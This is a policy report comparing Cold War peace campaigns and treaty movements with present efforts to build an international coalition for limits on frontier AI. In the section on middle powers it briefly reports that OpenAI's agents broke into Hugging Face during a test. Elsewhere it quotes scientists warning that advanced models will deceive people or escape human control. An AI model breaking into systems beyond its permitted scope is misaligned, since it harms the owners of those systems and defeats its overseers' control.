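The letter backfired, drawing protests from across the Western movement, even from Stop the Neutron Bomb, a Dutch group that communists had founded. An attack from Moscow was quite useful to campaigners whose opponents called them Moscow's helpers. But it also meant that no peace committee came to West Berlin. The independents didn't come either, because their governments wouldn't let them out. The only one of them to speak was the Hungarian novelist György Konrád, who happened to be living in the city. Others, including the Czechoslovak human rights group Charter 77, sent messages instead.

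### Letters to Prague, visits to Budapest and Warsaw

END had what Burke calls a "twin-track" policy. Its members talked to willing officials but put most of their effort into independent groups. The start was unpromising. In 1980 a Charter 77 signatory who used the name Václav Racek told Thompson that anyone who wanted peace should support the armies of the Western democracies.

Charter 77's own spokespeople were friendlier. In November 1981 they offered to cooperate on the understanding that peace was indivisible, meaning that states could not be securely at peace with each other while they practised violence and injustice against their own citizens. This went further than the appeal, which had asked only that citizens be free to take part. END accepted the principle in 1982 and wrote in 1984 that lasting peace required the "democratic transformation of Europe". In March 1985 Charter 77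 signatories answered with their own proposals, including two they described as taboo: that American and Soviet forces leave Europe, and that Germans decide whether to reunite.

The influence ran both ways. In *When peace invaded the East*, Mary Kaldor, one of END's leading members, quotes Jaroslav Šabata, a founder of Charter 77 and later a government minister. Šabata recalled that in 1982 he read an illegally circulated typescript about the new peace movements, found it close to his own thinking and decided to write an essay in response. Kaldor had every reason to remember the exchange fondly, but Šabata's account is specific and the essay exists.

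In Hungary, END tested its hope that official committees might make room for independent ones. Official tolerance helped one independent group there, but it lasted less than a year. Students and others formed the Peace Group for Dialogue in September 1982 and held public meetings on the official Peace Council's premises, one of them with 300 to 400 people. The following May, about 400 of its supporters joined an official march with their own banners. In July the police broke up the group's international peace camp and deported 13 Western visitors, and the group dissolved.

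Western campaigners ran much smaller risks than the people they visited. East Germany arrested Barbara Einhorn of END in December 1983, after she had met women peace activists, and held her for four days. Ladislav Lis, who did much to promote the dialogue from the Czechoslovak side, got 14 months in prison that year for distributing Charter 77 literature. The Soviet authorities put members of the Moscow Trust Group, a tiny independent peace group, in prison or psychiatric wards for activities such as collecting signatures. The East German secret police also had at least one informer inside END's working group on Germany. Most of these governments had persecuted dissidents long before END existed, so the contacts can't be blamed for every arrest. END publicised the cases and campaigned for the prisoners, but it is hard to tell whether that shortened anyone's sentence.

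Poland was the most awkward case. The independent trade union Solidarity operated openly for 16 months in 1980 and 1981, and END made very little effort to meet its members. Kaldor later admitted that the appeal's link between peace and human rights had at first been a "formality", included to establish the movement's integrity. An open letter in The Spectator (1982) mocked Thompson's references to Solidarity, comparing them to the advertising banners that light aircraft tow. The comparison was unkind but mostly fair for that period.

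Polish dissidents were blunter. In 1984 one underground group, KOS, wrote that the appeal's unbalanced demands continued "the spirit of Yalta", a reference to the 1945 conference that many Poles blamed for leaving them under Soviet control. Relations improved when a new group, Freedom and Peace, began campaigning against the compulsory military oath in 1985. In May 1987 it brought some 50 Western and 200 Polish activists together in a Warsaw church. They still disagreed about whether the West should disarm unilaterally, but they had found shared projects, such as defending conscientious objectors.

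### Fifty-nine empty places at Perugia

The Liaison Committee invited both official committees and independents to its 1984 convention in Perugia, Italy. The officials came, but fifty-nine invited independents did not, because their governments refused them permission to travel. At the opening session, protesters with red cloths tied over their mouths climbed onto the stage carrying placards naming the missing groups. Coates, who was chairing, asked them to leave the stage and said the demonstration did not help dialogue. The audience applauded both the protesters and Coates.

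The committee had discussed a stricter rule, admitting officials only if independents could come too, but governments could then have kept everyone away by refusing a few exit visas. Members also disagreed about strategy. Political parties, trade unions and the Russell Foundation tended to think that governments would deliver disarmament, so they wanted to keep talking to people close to governments. Most of the smaller peace groups thought disarmament would come only through pressure from citizens in both blocs.

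After Perugia some of the protesters set up the European Network for East-West Dialogue, which worked with independents and largely ignored the official committees. The British group, END, nearly broke up over whether to join. Thompson thought the Network would talk to a few intellectuals, leave the mass Western movements behind and possibly draw the secret police's attention to its Eastern contacts. When several of his colleagues attended its first seminar in February 1985, he announced that he was withdrawing from END. He changed his mind about leaving, and END stayed out of the Network.

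By the Coventry convention of 1987, the Soviet Peace Committee had new leaders and had welcomed END to Moscow. A significant number of Polish and Hungarian independents were able to attend the convention. Members still fought, this time because the Liaison Committee had invited the ruling communist parties. Coates wanted to respond warmly to Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, while Lynne Jones of END argued that reform would go further if people kept pressing from below. An American participant, Melinda Fine, noticed that the leaders spent hours on denied visas and apparently said little about the treaty then under negotiation. That treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December, abolished the missiles that END had begun by opposing.

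### What non-alignment was worth

The Russell Foundation says the treaty came about after "protracted efforts" by the campaign. Burke declines to judge END's effect on governments, which seems wiser, since Reagan and Gorbachev had many reasons to sign. He does think that without END, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), Britain's main anti-nuclear organisation, would have been markedly more pro-Soviet and would have appealed to fewer people. This is a former activist's guess, but CND did have some pro-Soviet leaders, and END members were there to argue with them.

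Several of END's Czechoslovak correspondents entered government after 1989. Gábor Fodor, one of the Hungarian students END visited, helped to found the party Fidesz and said the visitors had influenced his politics. Nobody could have planned on this in 1982, and an organiser today shouldn't count on anything similar.

Non-alignment led to years of quarrelling and to poor access to Soviet officials until 1986. It also failed to satisfy some of the people it was meant to. A Czechoslovak party newspaper accused Thompson of serving Washington, Polish dissidents accused the appeal of appeasing Moscow, and East German activists gradually turned away because they disliked the conventions.

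END achieved as much as it did partly because it was small. It never had more than 600 members, so its activists could pursue contacts that a large membership might have vetoed. A coalition of unions, churches and AI safety groups would have less freedom, and would probably be more like the Liaison Committee, whose members never agreed on whom they most needed to talk to.

### The doctors and Chazov's signature

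International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) avoided most of these arguments by choosing approved partners and keeping to one subject. Its joint leaders were two cardiologists, the American Bernard Lown and Yevgeny Chazov, the Soviet deputy health minister. Its members spoke as doctors about what a nuclear war would do to people and how little medicine could do for the survivors. Chazov (1985) opened his Nobel lecture, *Tragedy and Triumph of Reason*, with a science fiction story that no government would have had to disown. In the story, by the physicist Leo Szilard, visitors from a distant star find the Earth's cities in ruins.

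When IPPNW won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985, the official Soviet news agency promptly reported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nobel Peace Prize Won by Anti-War Physicians*. Soviet media had called the 1975 prize, awarded to the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov, a reward for "anti-Sovietism". END could not have got such friendly coverage in Moscow.

Then journalists found that Chazov had signed a 1973 letter attacking Sakharov. Helmut Kohl, the West German chancellor, and nine other Christian Democratic leaders asked the Nobel committee not to give Chazov the prize, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kohl Joins Nobel Protest* reported. They said that he was one of 25 signers and that the letter had led to Sakharov's internal exile in 1980. The claim about the exile is doubtful, because it came seven years after the letter and after Sakharov had denounced the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

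The letter was part of a press campaign that the KGB started, according to the website sakharov.space. A better-known letter from the same campaign had 40 signers, all members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, so Chazov's was probably a different one. They accused Sakharov of opposing détente, the easing of tension between the blocs. *About Sakharov, Dec ’73 (30.11)* (2016), from the underground Soviet bulletin A Chronicle of Current Events, records that he had wanted détente to go together with an end to the socialist countries' isolation. Otherwise, he argued, a disarmed world would face a powerful state that could hide everything behind "the mask of a love of peace". Charter 77 would soon make a similar argument to END.

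At a press conference in Oslo, reporters badgered Chazov about the letter. Time reported that a Soviet television reporter collapsed during the conference and that Lown and Chazov helped resuscitate him. The rescue was a striking example of medical cooperation, but it did not answer the reporters' questions about the letter. Western newspapers were scathing about the award. Humanistische Union's *6.3 IPPNW* (2026) quotes headlines from the German branch's own history of IPPNW, including "Nobel Peace Fraud" from the Wall Street Journal.

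Critics also accused IPPNW of ignoring Soviet human rights abuses. Its narrow mandate was a fair defence, since it at least treated all countries alike by not commenting on human rights in any of them. But that defence didn't apply to Chazov, who had publicly sided with the Soviet state against one of its best-known critics. A coalition that limits its own statements can still be criticised for what its partners have said in the past.

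The committee gave the prize as planned and Chazov delivered his lecture, so IPPNW lost good publicity over the controversy but not the award. It is harder to know whether it also lost support among doctors. Its focus on the medical effects of nuclear war probably helped it keep that support, because a doctor who joined to explain burns and radiation sickness did not need to trust Chazov's politics.

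### Scientists who meet behind closed doors

In 1955 Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear weapons. This led to the Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village that hosted the first one in 1957. Scientists attended as individuals and talked mostly in private, which let them explore ideas that their governments had not yet accepted. Pugwash is a model for discussing how inspectors might check a treaty, but it had no mass membership and didn't organise marches, so it is a poor model for persuading voters to support one.

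In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels invokes the same 1955 manifesto when describing the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Two Chinese and two Western scientists started these meetings in October 2023: Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Geoffrey Hinton has joined later sessions. The participant list in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* shows which statements each person signed.

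The group has met five times, in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. In Beijing in 2024 the scientists recommended red lines for AI development, and in Shanghai in 2025 they addressed the risk of AI systems that do not share human aims, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. So Chinese and Western experts have jointly endorsed the central concern of the AI safety movement, at meetings in China and abroad.

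The London declaration of 2026 focused on misuse of AI. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) says the signers expect people with minimal technical skill to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and expect biological misuse to follow soon after. They asked governments to recognise a common threat and coordinate against it. They also warned that humans might lose control of increasingly autonomous systems, but only as one of the broader challenges ahead.

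Tsinghua's summary mentions no halt to development, no restrictions on chips and no cyberattacks by governments. It describes only non-state attackers, whom Washington and Beijing can both oppose without admitting anything. That may reflect the topic of the meeting, but it is also how people with official positions would be expected to reach agreement. An assembly of Nobel laureates and other experts near Rome in July 2026 was less cautious about states. It called for a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI into the control of nuclear weapons, according to Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. Clarke mentions staff from three American AI companies among the participants but nobody from China.

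Approved partners can also promote their government's positions. Xiao Qian, writing for Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at the same university, reasonably argued in September 2026 that scientists had already discussed many of the technical questions, including at IDAIS, and that the main obstacles were political. Xiao also asked both sides to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions before official talks, which would mostly restrain the United States. A coalition with conservative members who support chip controls would have to decide whether to publish such a request under its own name.

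### Speaking about AI from inside China

Some senior Chinese scientists have gone much further than the London declaration. Zeng Yi signed both the 2023 call to pause the training of giant models and the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). He told the UN Security Council that humans had given superintelligence no "practical reasons why they should protect humankind". Yao has warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". The institute has an interest in showing that China might agree to a halt, but anyone can check these public statements.

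Yao, Zeng and Xue Lan also belong to the leadership of China's AI safety institute, according to a later version from MIRI. Tsinghua advertised Xue's appearance on the Sanders panel on one of its own websites, in *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (Tsinghua I-AIIG, 2026). So it seems that a prominent Chinese scientist can sign a call for a pause, talk about extinction abroad and keep his position. But people who were warned off or decided not to sign would not appear in such a list. The experience of a dean with state appointments is also weak evidence of what would happen to a student who collected signatures against a Chinese AI company.

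It is unclear whether China has an organised public campaign for AI limits. Sacks's remark that there are no such groups doesn't settle this, because a small group there would have good reason to avoid attention and would be unlikely to tell him. A coalition that repeats his claim may insult people it would like to meet, but it will look naive if it claims without evidence that such groups exist.

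People in China would run a greater risk by taking a foreign coalition's money or organising for it than by signing a statement. Since 2017 Chinese law has required foreign non-profits to register with the police, or to clear temporary projects through a Chinese partner, before they work on the mainland, and it forbids people there to take money from groups that have done neither. A Western coalition that paid a volunteer in Shanghai could therefore put that person in legal trouble, even if the volunteer's leaflets only repeated what Xi Jinping has said himself.

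Chinese researchers and students abroad can speak more freely than those in China, just as Czechoslovak exiles in London were able to translate and promote Charter 77's letters. But many have family in China and plan to return, so they should decide for themselves whether a coalition uses their names.

### Which partners to choose

The most practical course for an AI coalition in 2026 is probably to invite approved scientists to speak and to sign particular statements, but keep them off the steering group. The coalition should list their official posts next to their names. Before the event, it also has to check what they have signed in the past, including statements in Chinese. Chazov's letter, for example, was 12 years old and had already appeared in the Soviet press.

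The coalition should not recruit independent critics inside China, since it can't protect them, but it should answer those who make contact. It needs to agree in advance what it will do if the authorities punish one of these critics, because the guests Beijing has approved may threaten to leave if it protests. Some members will find this too cautious and others too friendly to Beijing. IPPNW and END drew the same complaints, though from different people.

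A campaign can reasonably choose to work without people from a rival power. The American nuclear freeze campaign did well without a Soviet member group, and the Soviet speakers it once invited mostly caused it trouble. But an American AI campaign with no Chinese voices has a weaker answer to people who insist that nobody in China shares its concern.

| Partners | Benefits | Costs | Best precedent |
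|---|---|---|---|
| People the rival government approves of | They can travel and publish, and their government may listen to them | Their past statements become the coalition's problem, and they avoid criticising their own state | IPPNW |
| Independent critics | They show that the demand has support inside the rival country, and make it harder to call the coalition that government's tool | They risk surveillance, job loss or prison, and have little access to officials | European Network for East-West Dialogue |
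| Both | The coalition keeps a channel to officials and can speak up for independents | Members quarrel over invitations, and often only the officials can come | END |
| Neither | The coalition has nobody to vet and puts nobody in danger | It has no supporters to point to in the rival country | The American nuclear freeze campaign |

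## Campaigning through countries outside the United States and China

A coalition with little influence in Washington or Beijing can try to build support first among middle powers, meaning countries other than the United States and China that have diplomatic weight. The campaigns against landmines and nuclear weapons did this, and both won treaties that the most heavily armed countries refused to sign. AI campaigners had their best opportunity in September 2026, when leaders from 20 countries asked for international oversight of frontier AI.

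### The call of 21 September

Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) as world leaders arrived in New York for the UN General Assembly. Stubb and Støre wanted companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They wanted governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region have access to trusted evaluation. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses agreed thresholds.

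None of the signatories asked for a slowdown. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale* relays interviews that Stubb and Støre gave to Politico. Stubb said he would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check civil nuclear sites. He would put it inside the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that people didn't reject the idea just because it involved the UN. Støre hoped that the G7 and Britain's coming presidency of the G20 would take up the subject, because smaller forums are more focused.

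Campaigners who cite the call will find conflicting counts of its endorsers. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) correctly states that it began with 22 endorsers from 20 countries. These included both Finland's president and its prime minister, and Ursula von der Leyen, who signed for the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) counted 21 countries plus the Commission. Stanciuc probably counted Finland twice, since CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* still counted 22 leaders that day, which suggests that no other country had joined. The call remained open, but no government seems to have publicly announced joining later.

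The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Latin America was also absent, and the only African signatories were the presidents of Kenya and South Africa.

On 9 November President Macron of France hosted a meeting, mostly by video, that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it. All except France had already endorsed the September call, so Macron gained little new government support. He did better with companies. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists ten that signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google and Meta did not sign. Bessent took part for the United States, which did not sign. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone also attended without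 signing, according to the news site Arab48.

### What civil society groups made of it

The Future of Life Institute welcomed the September call and immediately asked for more. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, its president, Aguirre (2026), wanted every country to require licenses for AI systems before development and again before release. He also wanted liability for companies, criminal liability for executives and a halt to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI with little human help. Companies that failed basic safety requirements would lose access to the country's market. A government could adopt all of these measures without waiting for a treaty, so they are more practical for a campaigner in Oslo or Nairobi than a proposal that begins with Washington and Beijing.

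In *We must pressure AI companies*, the institute's policy director, Brakel (2026), credited the leaders with recognising that companies can't manage the risks alone. He worried most that governments might shield companies from liability in return for their cooperation. He also asked countries to invest in hardware that could verify a later deal between the United States and China. Middle powers have helped develop verification before. In 1976 Sweden proposed an international group of seismologists to study how to detect nuclear tests, and their work became a basis for the monitoring system of the 1996 test ban treaty.

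A week later, the civil society organisations that demanded a moratorium complained in a statement reprinted by Media Rights Agenda that after each warning "governments continue to discuss future regulation". On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries proposed an international body to set containment standards for AI with advanced hacking abilities and keep a registry of incidents, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The French Center for AI Safety said that the Paris Call was too weak. Companies promised to provide ways to shut models down and accepted outside testing, but the signatories did not agree on a shared limit to the risk.

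### Distance and leverage

One reason to approach middle powers first is that they are less involved in the rivalry between the United States and China. A campaign whose most visible backer is, for example, Norway's prime minister is harder to accuse of serving Beijing. Middle powers can also establish a norm, so that governments outside the agreement have to explain why they won't accept limits that many others have accepted.

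The September call will look more independent of the United States and China to some observers than to others. Eleven of the 20 countries belong to NATO, and Australia is also an American ally. The list isn't simply Western, since South Africa and the United Arab Emirates belong to BRICS, a group in which China is the largest economy, and Kazakhstan borders China. But a Chinese newspaper could still easily describe the call as a Western project. A coalition would gain more from winning over Brazil or Indonesia than from adding another NATO member.

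Middle powers also have some leverage over companies. At a conference during the UN week, Nicolas Moës of The Future Society and a California state senator argued that strict rules in a few places shape AI everywhere. According to El Cronista, they said that frontier models cost too much to train for companies to build a separate one for each jurisdiction, so companies will follow the strictest standard. This is plausible for anything that companies must build into a model during training, but less convincing for rules about sale, because companies can change a product's settings by region or withhold it. In 2024 Meta kept some of its models out of the European Union, citing uncertainty about the rules.

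Chip manufacturing gives a few middle powers stronger leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands signed both the September call and the Paris one. If countries in the supply chain made sales conditional on inspection, the United States could not simply ignore them. So far, the Dutch government has restricted ASML's sales to China, largely at American urging. Using the same leverage against the United States, an ally that guarantees Dutch security, would take far more political courage.

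The main objection to campaigning through middle powers is that it leaves out the United States and China. Middle powers can regulate what is sold in their markets, but a model can do damage before anyone sells it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a Norwegian rule about products on sale in Norway would not have prevented that. Even testing depends on American consent. For a time, the Trump administration stopped American companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. It lifted the block on 11 October but could impose another.

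### The landmine treaty

In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa before the end of the following year to sign a complete ban on antipersonnel mines. Existing talks under a UN weapons convention worked by consensus, so any country that wanted to keep its mines could block a ban. Axworthy's talks were open only to governments that accepted the aim. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, among other changes, and stayed out when the others refused. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty, but Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not.

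There is decent evidence that some countries that never joined the mine ban treaty changed their conduct. The United States has barely used antipersonnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, and Israel stopped making them. The recorded trade in them has almost disappeared. Landmine Monitor, the campaign's own research project, found new use by only a handful of governments in most years of the 2010s. It recorded over 9,000 casualties from mines and other abandoned explosives in 1999 and under 4,000 in 2013.

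It is harder to say how much of this the treaty caused. Congress suspended American exports of mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, so public pressure may have changed American conduct first and produced the treaty later. American policy also remained reversible. Obama restricted the use of mines in 2014, Trump removed most of those restrictions in 2020, and Biden restored them in 2022 but sent mines to Ukraine two years later.

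Russia's conduct is the most serious evidence against relying on such a norm. Its army has laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine since 2022, and Landmine Monitor's casualty count for 2024 was back above 6,000. In 2025 Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty because they didn't want to give up a weapon that Russia was using. Finland's withdrawal took effect in January 2026, eight months before Stubb launched the AI call. Even a government that clearly values international rules would not keep one that its most dangerous neighbour ignored.

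### The nuclear ban treaty

In July 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons outright. The nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the negotiations, as did almost all their allies. The treaty took effect in January 2021 and had more than 70 members by the end of 2025, none of which had nuclear weapons or relied on an ally's.

Many of the governments behind the AI call did not support the treaty banning nuclear weapons. The Netherlands cast the only vote against it, and Singapore abstained. Ireland, Kazakhstan and South Africa have joined the treaty, but more than half of the 20 countries behind the call depend on American nuclear weapons for their defence. They have good relations with Washington partly because they don't confront it on issues like the nuclear ban.

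The treaty has had little visible effect on the nuclear-armed states. All nine are modernising their weapons, and China's stockpile has more than doubled since 2017. Supporters point to smaller effects. ABP, a large Dutch pension fund, announced in January 2018 that it would sell its investments in producers of nuclear weapons. In 2020 the American government wrote to countries that had ratified the treaty, urging them to withdraw. The letter suggests that the government expected the norm to cause trouble eventually, but it does not show that the treaty changed weapons policy.

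The landmine treaty banned weapons that generals could mostly replace at moderate cost, whereas the nuclear ban treaty covered weapons that nuclear-armed states think their survival depends on. Officials in Washington and Beijing now talk about frontier AI more like nuclear weapons than landmines, which makes it less likely that embarrassment alone will restrain them. AI companies are easier to influence than a missile force in that they need foreign customers, investors and suppliers. An AI treaty modeled on the landmine treaty would therefore have to work mainly through companies, and it would do little about a secret military project.

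### Two classes of state

Building support among middle powers can also divide a coalition, because richer and poorer countries may want different things from a limit. A government with few AI companies could see a halt as a way for the leading countries to keep their advantage by stopping others from catching up.

The usual example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. It recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had all exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, members get access to civil nuclear technology, and the treaty obliges them all to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty set no deadline for disarmament, and the world's nuclear stockpile kept growing for almost two decades, to a peak of around 70,000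 warheads in 1986. India refused to join, calling the treaty discriminatory, and tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998.

An unequal treaty can still attract members. Almost every country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because most governments cared more about stopping a neighbour from getting the bomb than about getting their own. Many also wanted help with nuclear power. But resentment at the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states lasted, and it helped lead to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

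An AI limit need not have this structure. Suppose the largest model in a leading country used 100 units of computation in training, while the largest in a poorer country used 5. The limit's effect on this gap depends on how negotiators write the rule.

| Rule | Leading country | Poorer country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may train a model larger than its own largest | 100 | 5 | 20 to 1 |
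| Nobody may train a model above 100 units | 100 | Up to 100 | As low as 1 to 1 |
| No limit; the leader grows tenfold and the other fivefold | 1,000 | 25 | 40 to 1 |

The growth rates are invented, but they illustrate how racing can leave countries more unequal than stopping would. A common ceiling looks much fairer than freezing each country at its present level, but it would help only countries that could buy enough chips to reach it, and the states that wrote the treaty would control those chips. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has this problem, since the United States and China would lead it.

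Computation is also an imperfect measure of who benefits. A country might care less about training its own frontier model than about using someone else's in its hospitals, at a price it can afford and without the risk that a foreign government will cut off access.

### Two climate networks

Climate campaigners divided over a similar question in 2007. The Climate Action Network, founded in 1989, had coordinated environmental organisations at the UN climate talks for years. At the Bali conference that December, groups including Friends of the Earth International, the peasants' movement La Via Campesina and Focus on the Global South formed Climate Justice Now! as a separate network.

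The two networks disagreed about carbon markets, among other things. Under the Kyoto Protocol, rich countries could meet part of their targets by paying for emission cuts in poorer ones. Many members of the older network accepted these markets, or at least thought no agreement was possible without them. The new network's members said that the markets let rich countries keep polluting, and that some of the projects they funded pushed poor communities off their land. They wanted rich countries to leave fossil fuels in the ground and pay for the damage they had already done.

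The groups also worked differently. The Climate Action Network specialised in lobbying delegates and following draft texts in detail, which critics thought made it too willing to accept whatever was proposed. The division was not simply between North and South, since the older network had many members in poorer countries and the new one had European activists.

Unlike the rival Japanese councils, the two networks soon found a way to coexist. The UN climate secretariat treated both as representatives of environmental organisations, and they shared the speaking time reserved for such groups. A successor to Climate Justice Now! later took over its share. In Copenhagen in 2009, members of both networks joined a large march. Four days later, Climate Justice Now! helped organise an attempt to hold a people's assembly at the conference centre, a tactic that many in the older network would not have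 chosen. In Warsaw in 2013, WWF and Oxfam walked out of the talks together with Friends of the Earth International.

Neither network got all it wanted. The Paris Agreement kept carbon markets, but in 2022 governments agreed to set up a fund for climate damage in vulnerable countries, which both wings of the movement had demanded. The division between them didn't prevent the fund, though campaigners can't take all the credit for it, because small island states had been asking for something like it since 1991.

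AI campaigners could copy this arrangement if organisations in poorer countries decided to form their own network. But it worked partly because the climate groups had to share speaking time at an annual negotiation that both needed to attend. There is not yet a negotiation on frontier AI that would give two networks the same reason to cooperate.

### What organisations in poorer countries want

Some organisations in Africa, Asia and Latin America already support a moratorium. Media Rights Agenda in Nigeria signed the September statement alongside other members of IFEX, an international network for freedom of expression. The signers also objected to a "handful of private companies" deciding how much danger the public should accept. That complaint is especially strong from a group in Lagos, because none of the leading companies is Nigerian and no Nigerian regulator can inspect them.

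Outright opposition from such organisations is harder to find. The two networks that criticised "neocolonial structures" in July did not reject a halt. No prominent civil society organisation in these regions seems to have publicly opposed a moratorium on the grounds that it would lock in inequality. This may only be because few have had the time or staff to take a position on a demand written mostly by campaigners in richer countries.

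Governments have been clearer about wanting more AI than about wanting limits on it. In 2024 over 140 countries co-sponsored a Chinese resolution at the UN General Assembly on helping developing countries build AI capacity. At a summit in Kigali the following year, African governments proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent. Both are compatible with limits on frontier models, since African countries could accept such limits and still build diagnostic tools for hospitals and software in local languages. But a minister who has just asked for data centres will want to know what a proposed halt covers before endorsing it.

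Because China sponsored that resolution, if a coalition starts asking for wider access to AI, American critics may notice that Beijing asks for the same thing and repeat the charge that the campaign serves China. The best reply is probably to name the African organisations that asked for wider access, provided that the coalition did consult them.

### Terms that could answer the objection

Poorer countries would find a limit easier to accept if it came with shared access to safe AI. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Canadian think tank CIGI, is the most explicit on this, calling for international cooperation to provide widespread access to safe AI and distribute the income from AI fairly. The September leaders said only that oversight should not widen the gap, and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) describes AI that should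 be "widely available to all". Neither statement obliges companies to lower prices or governments to share chips. The moratorium's five conditions don't include access, although its signers list the concentration of wealth among AI's harms.

The September call is strongest on evaluation capacity, meaning the people and equipment to test a model independently. This would cost much less than a share of AI's profits, and safety campaigners have good reason to want it. Singapore already has a safety institute that develops tests, and its prime minister said he wanted to "bring more countries along". Kenya and Moldova could each share an institute with their neighbours instead of building their own. They would still need companies to let them examine the models, and Britain's experience shows that a foreign government can prevent that.

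Who takes part in decisions is the hardest term to settle. The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, have asked for a more inclusive dialogue on AI governance, which is easier to offer than a vote. The September leaders did not specify the rules of any new institution, and the forums that Støre prefers would exclude most poor countries, since the G7 has no African member and the G20 has only South Africa and the African Union. But if every UN member had an equal vote, the United States would almost certainly stay out. Negotiators might let a small group decide urgent technical questions, such as whether a model has crossed a threshold, and require wider consent to change the threshold. None of the current proposals seems to settle this, and campaigners could take a draft to Kenya or Brazil before they show it to the United States.

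## Rules that hold a coalition together, and what to do when it divides

The campaigns against landmines and nuclear weapons kept hundreds of organisations together long enough to see governments sign a treaty. A third campaign, Stop Killer Robots, has lasted since 2013 without one. All three publish some of their rules, so an AI coalition could easily copy them. But the rules have drawbacks, and it is hard to tell how much they helped keep the campaigns together.

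### How three disarmament campaigns are organised

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines began in 1992 with a handful of organisations and no central office. Its first coordinator, Jody Williams, shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the campaign. In *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, Williams (1999) explained that she thought the lack of a headquarters was a strength because nobody could tell members how to campaign, and members could not leave the work to somebody else. They met regularly to agree on strategy and joint actions, but otherwise each national campaign chose the work that suited its own country.

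The campaign now has staff, a board and the legal duties of a registered charity, all of which it shares with the Cluster Munition Coalition. Under the terms in ICBL-CMC's *Become a member*, an organisation pays no fee but must endorse the goals of both campaigns, even if it plans to work on only one weapon. In countries that already have a national campaign, new organisations work through it instead of joining directly.

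The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) has more detailed rules. ICAN (2025) asks partners to support the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, identify publicly with the campaign, tell ICAN's staff about their plans and work non-violently. Joining is free, according to ICAN Australia's *Partners*. The steering group has between 8 and 12 partners, each with one vote regardless of size, and none can serve more than six years in a row. The group seeks consensus and, if it can't reach it, decides by a majority of all its members. But the steering group approves its own new members, so partners outside it who dislike its decisions can complain or leave but can't vote it out.

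Stop Killer Robots had a similar arrangement. Under the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Terms of Reference* (2018), the steering committee sought consensus and then voted, but needed only a majority of those present. When it decided by email, it counted silence as agreement. Companies, politicians and journalists could endorse the campaign's call but not join, and Stop Killer Robots' *Membership Procedures* (2021) kept that distinction. The voting rule may have changed since 2018, as the current terms of reference are available only on request, according to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*.

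| | Landmine campaign | ICAN | Stop Killer Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Over 1,200 organisations in 1999 | 731 organisations in 2025 | 301 organisations in 2025 |
| To join | Endorse the goals and a pledge | Pledge to support the 2017 treaty | Endorse a treaty and a code of conduct |
| Steering group | Board shared with the cluster munitions campaign | 8 to 12 partners | 9 members in its 2025 report, 12 on its website |
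| If consensus fails | Unclear from its public terms | Majority of the whole steering group | Majority of those present (2018 rule) |
| Money | Governments and foundations | Governments, foundations and individuals | Mostly through one Swiss foundation |
| National groups | Choose their own work | May skip any action | Run their own activities, some with central support |
| Who speaks for the whole | Its coordinator in the early years | Nobody specified; in practice the executive director | Committee approves texts issued in the campaign's name |
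| Known disputes | Credit for the Nobel prize | None in its own reports | None in its own reports |

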